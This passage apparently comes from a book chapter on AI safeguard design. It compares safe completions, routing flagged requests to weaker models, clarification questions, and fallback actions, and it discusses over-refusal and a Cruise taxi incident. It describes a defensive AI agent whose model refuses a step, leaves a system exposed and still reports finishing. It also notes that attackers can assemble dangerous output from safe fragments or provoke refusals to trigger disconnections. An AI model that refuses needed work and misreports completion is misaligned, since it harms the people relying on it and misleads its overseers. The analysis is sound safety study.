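OpenAI's safe completions are one way to produce such answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training based on whether the model's output is safe, whereas older refusal training was based on the intent behind the request. The training penalises unsafe replies in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including replies that help indirectly. A model trained this way might answer a question about toxic gas from household cleaners by explaining which products not to mix and what to do after exposure, but leave out instructions for making the gas.

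OpenAI found that the method made models safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made the models much more helpful. Part of the evidence compares GPT-5 with the earlier model o3, which differed in other ways, but controlled experiments gave similar results. The main weakness is that the model has to know which details are dangerous. Fable 5.1's answers about illegal drugs show how a partial answer can reveal too much. An attacker can also combine several safe pieces of information into something dangerous.

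*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious method, in which the model refuses the same requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. This reduces what users lose when the model refuses, without releasing anything it would have withheld.

Fable 5 instead passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and later sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, but from a model with less dangerous abilities. In Fable 5.1, the classifiers trigger so consistently on cybersecurity tests that Anthropic considers the model's performance on them nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. The method is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or refuses to use it.

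Routing also makes it harder for people to know what they are using. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic tells users when it switches models for a flagged request, but it also launched Fable 5 with some invisible safeguards. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted two days after the launch. It had reasoned that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, and that it could target invisible ones more narrowly. Users who don't know they got a weaker answer can't look for a better one, which adds to $W$.

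Asking for clarification is useful when the reply is good evidence of what the user intends. Suppose a request has a 2% chance of being harmful and the threshold is 1%. If 90% of harmless users can answer a follow-up question convincingly but only 30% of malicious ones can, a convincing answer lowers the probability of harm to about 0.7%, and the gate can release the request. If malicious users are equally convincing, the probability stays at 2%. Clarification therefore works better when the system is unsure what an honest user wants than when a user is trying to deceive it. It also requires someone who is available and paying attention, and people who approve requests out of habit may not be paying attention.

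Graded release in the basal ganglia sense means performing the same action more weakly, as when a half-open gate in the foraging robot made a movement run at half strength. Not all of these alternatives work that way. Safe completions come closest, since a model can include more or less detail on the same subject. But the result is still a different answer, chosen for its safety, whereas the robot's weak movements were often useless. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades replies on a five-point scale from a full answer to a complete shutdown, but the scale partly measures tone. A refusal that cites policy is rated more severe than a plain one, though both may withhold the same information.

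Routing to a weaker model is closer to selecting another channel. The classifier still makes a yes-or-no decision about the stronger model, and if it decides no, the weaker model responds instead. Asking for clarification is a temporary hold, much like the extra inhibition that may give a monkey time to work out whether an object is worth looking at.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

All these calculations assume that blocking a harmful action causes no harm of its own. That is true of most chat requests, but not of a self-driving car that develops a fault on a motorway. If the car's gate blocks every uncertain manoeuvre, the car may stop in a fast lane, where another vehicle could hit it within seconds.

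Let $D$ be the expected cost of doing nothing, and suppose that continuing costs $H$ if it goes wrong and nothing otherwise. Continuing is then better when

$$p < \frac{D}{H}$$

If $H$ is 1,000 and stopping in the lane costs 300, the car should keep driving unless the chance of a crash exceeds 30%. That is an alarming risk, and it is justified only because the alternative is so bad. If the car can instead slow down and pull onto the hard shoulder at an expected cost of 20, the threshold for continuing normally falls to 2%, so a good fallback allows the gate to be strict again.

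When a fault forces an automated vehicle to pull over, engineers call the state it aims to reach a minimal risk condition. Reaching it takes steering, brakes and some working sensors, so the fallback needs parts that survive the original fault. A passive hold is not enough, because a car that loses all power can't steer itself to the shoulder.

A planned fallback can also be wrong for the situation. In San Francisco in 2023, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying still would have been safer. Designers therefore need more than one fallback and a reliable way to tell which one applies.

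Balogh's gate handles the same problem when it arises, by permitting the highest-scoring action when every action scores badly. This works only as well as the scores, which are likely to be least reliable in an emergency. People can instead choose a fallback in advance, test it, and put it on the list of permitted actions, since a default-deny gate might otherwise block it.

AI agents can face this problem when they defend computer systems. Campbell and colleagues describe an agent that detects an intrusion, analyses the malware and hardens the machine. If the agent's underlying model refuses one of these steps, the agent may leave the system exposed and still report that it has finished. A person who met the same refusal could rephrase the request or do the work by hand.

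For this agent, a planned fallback might disconnect the affected machine from the network, preserve the evidence, alert a person and record which steps remain undone. This would do little harm if the machine were a spare laptop, but disconnecting a hospital's records server could endanger patients, and an attacker who knew the plan might trigger the disconnection by provoking a refusal. The hospital would need a different fallback, such as switching to a clean backup server before isolating the original.
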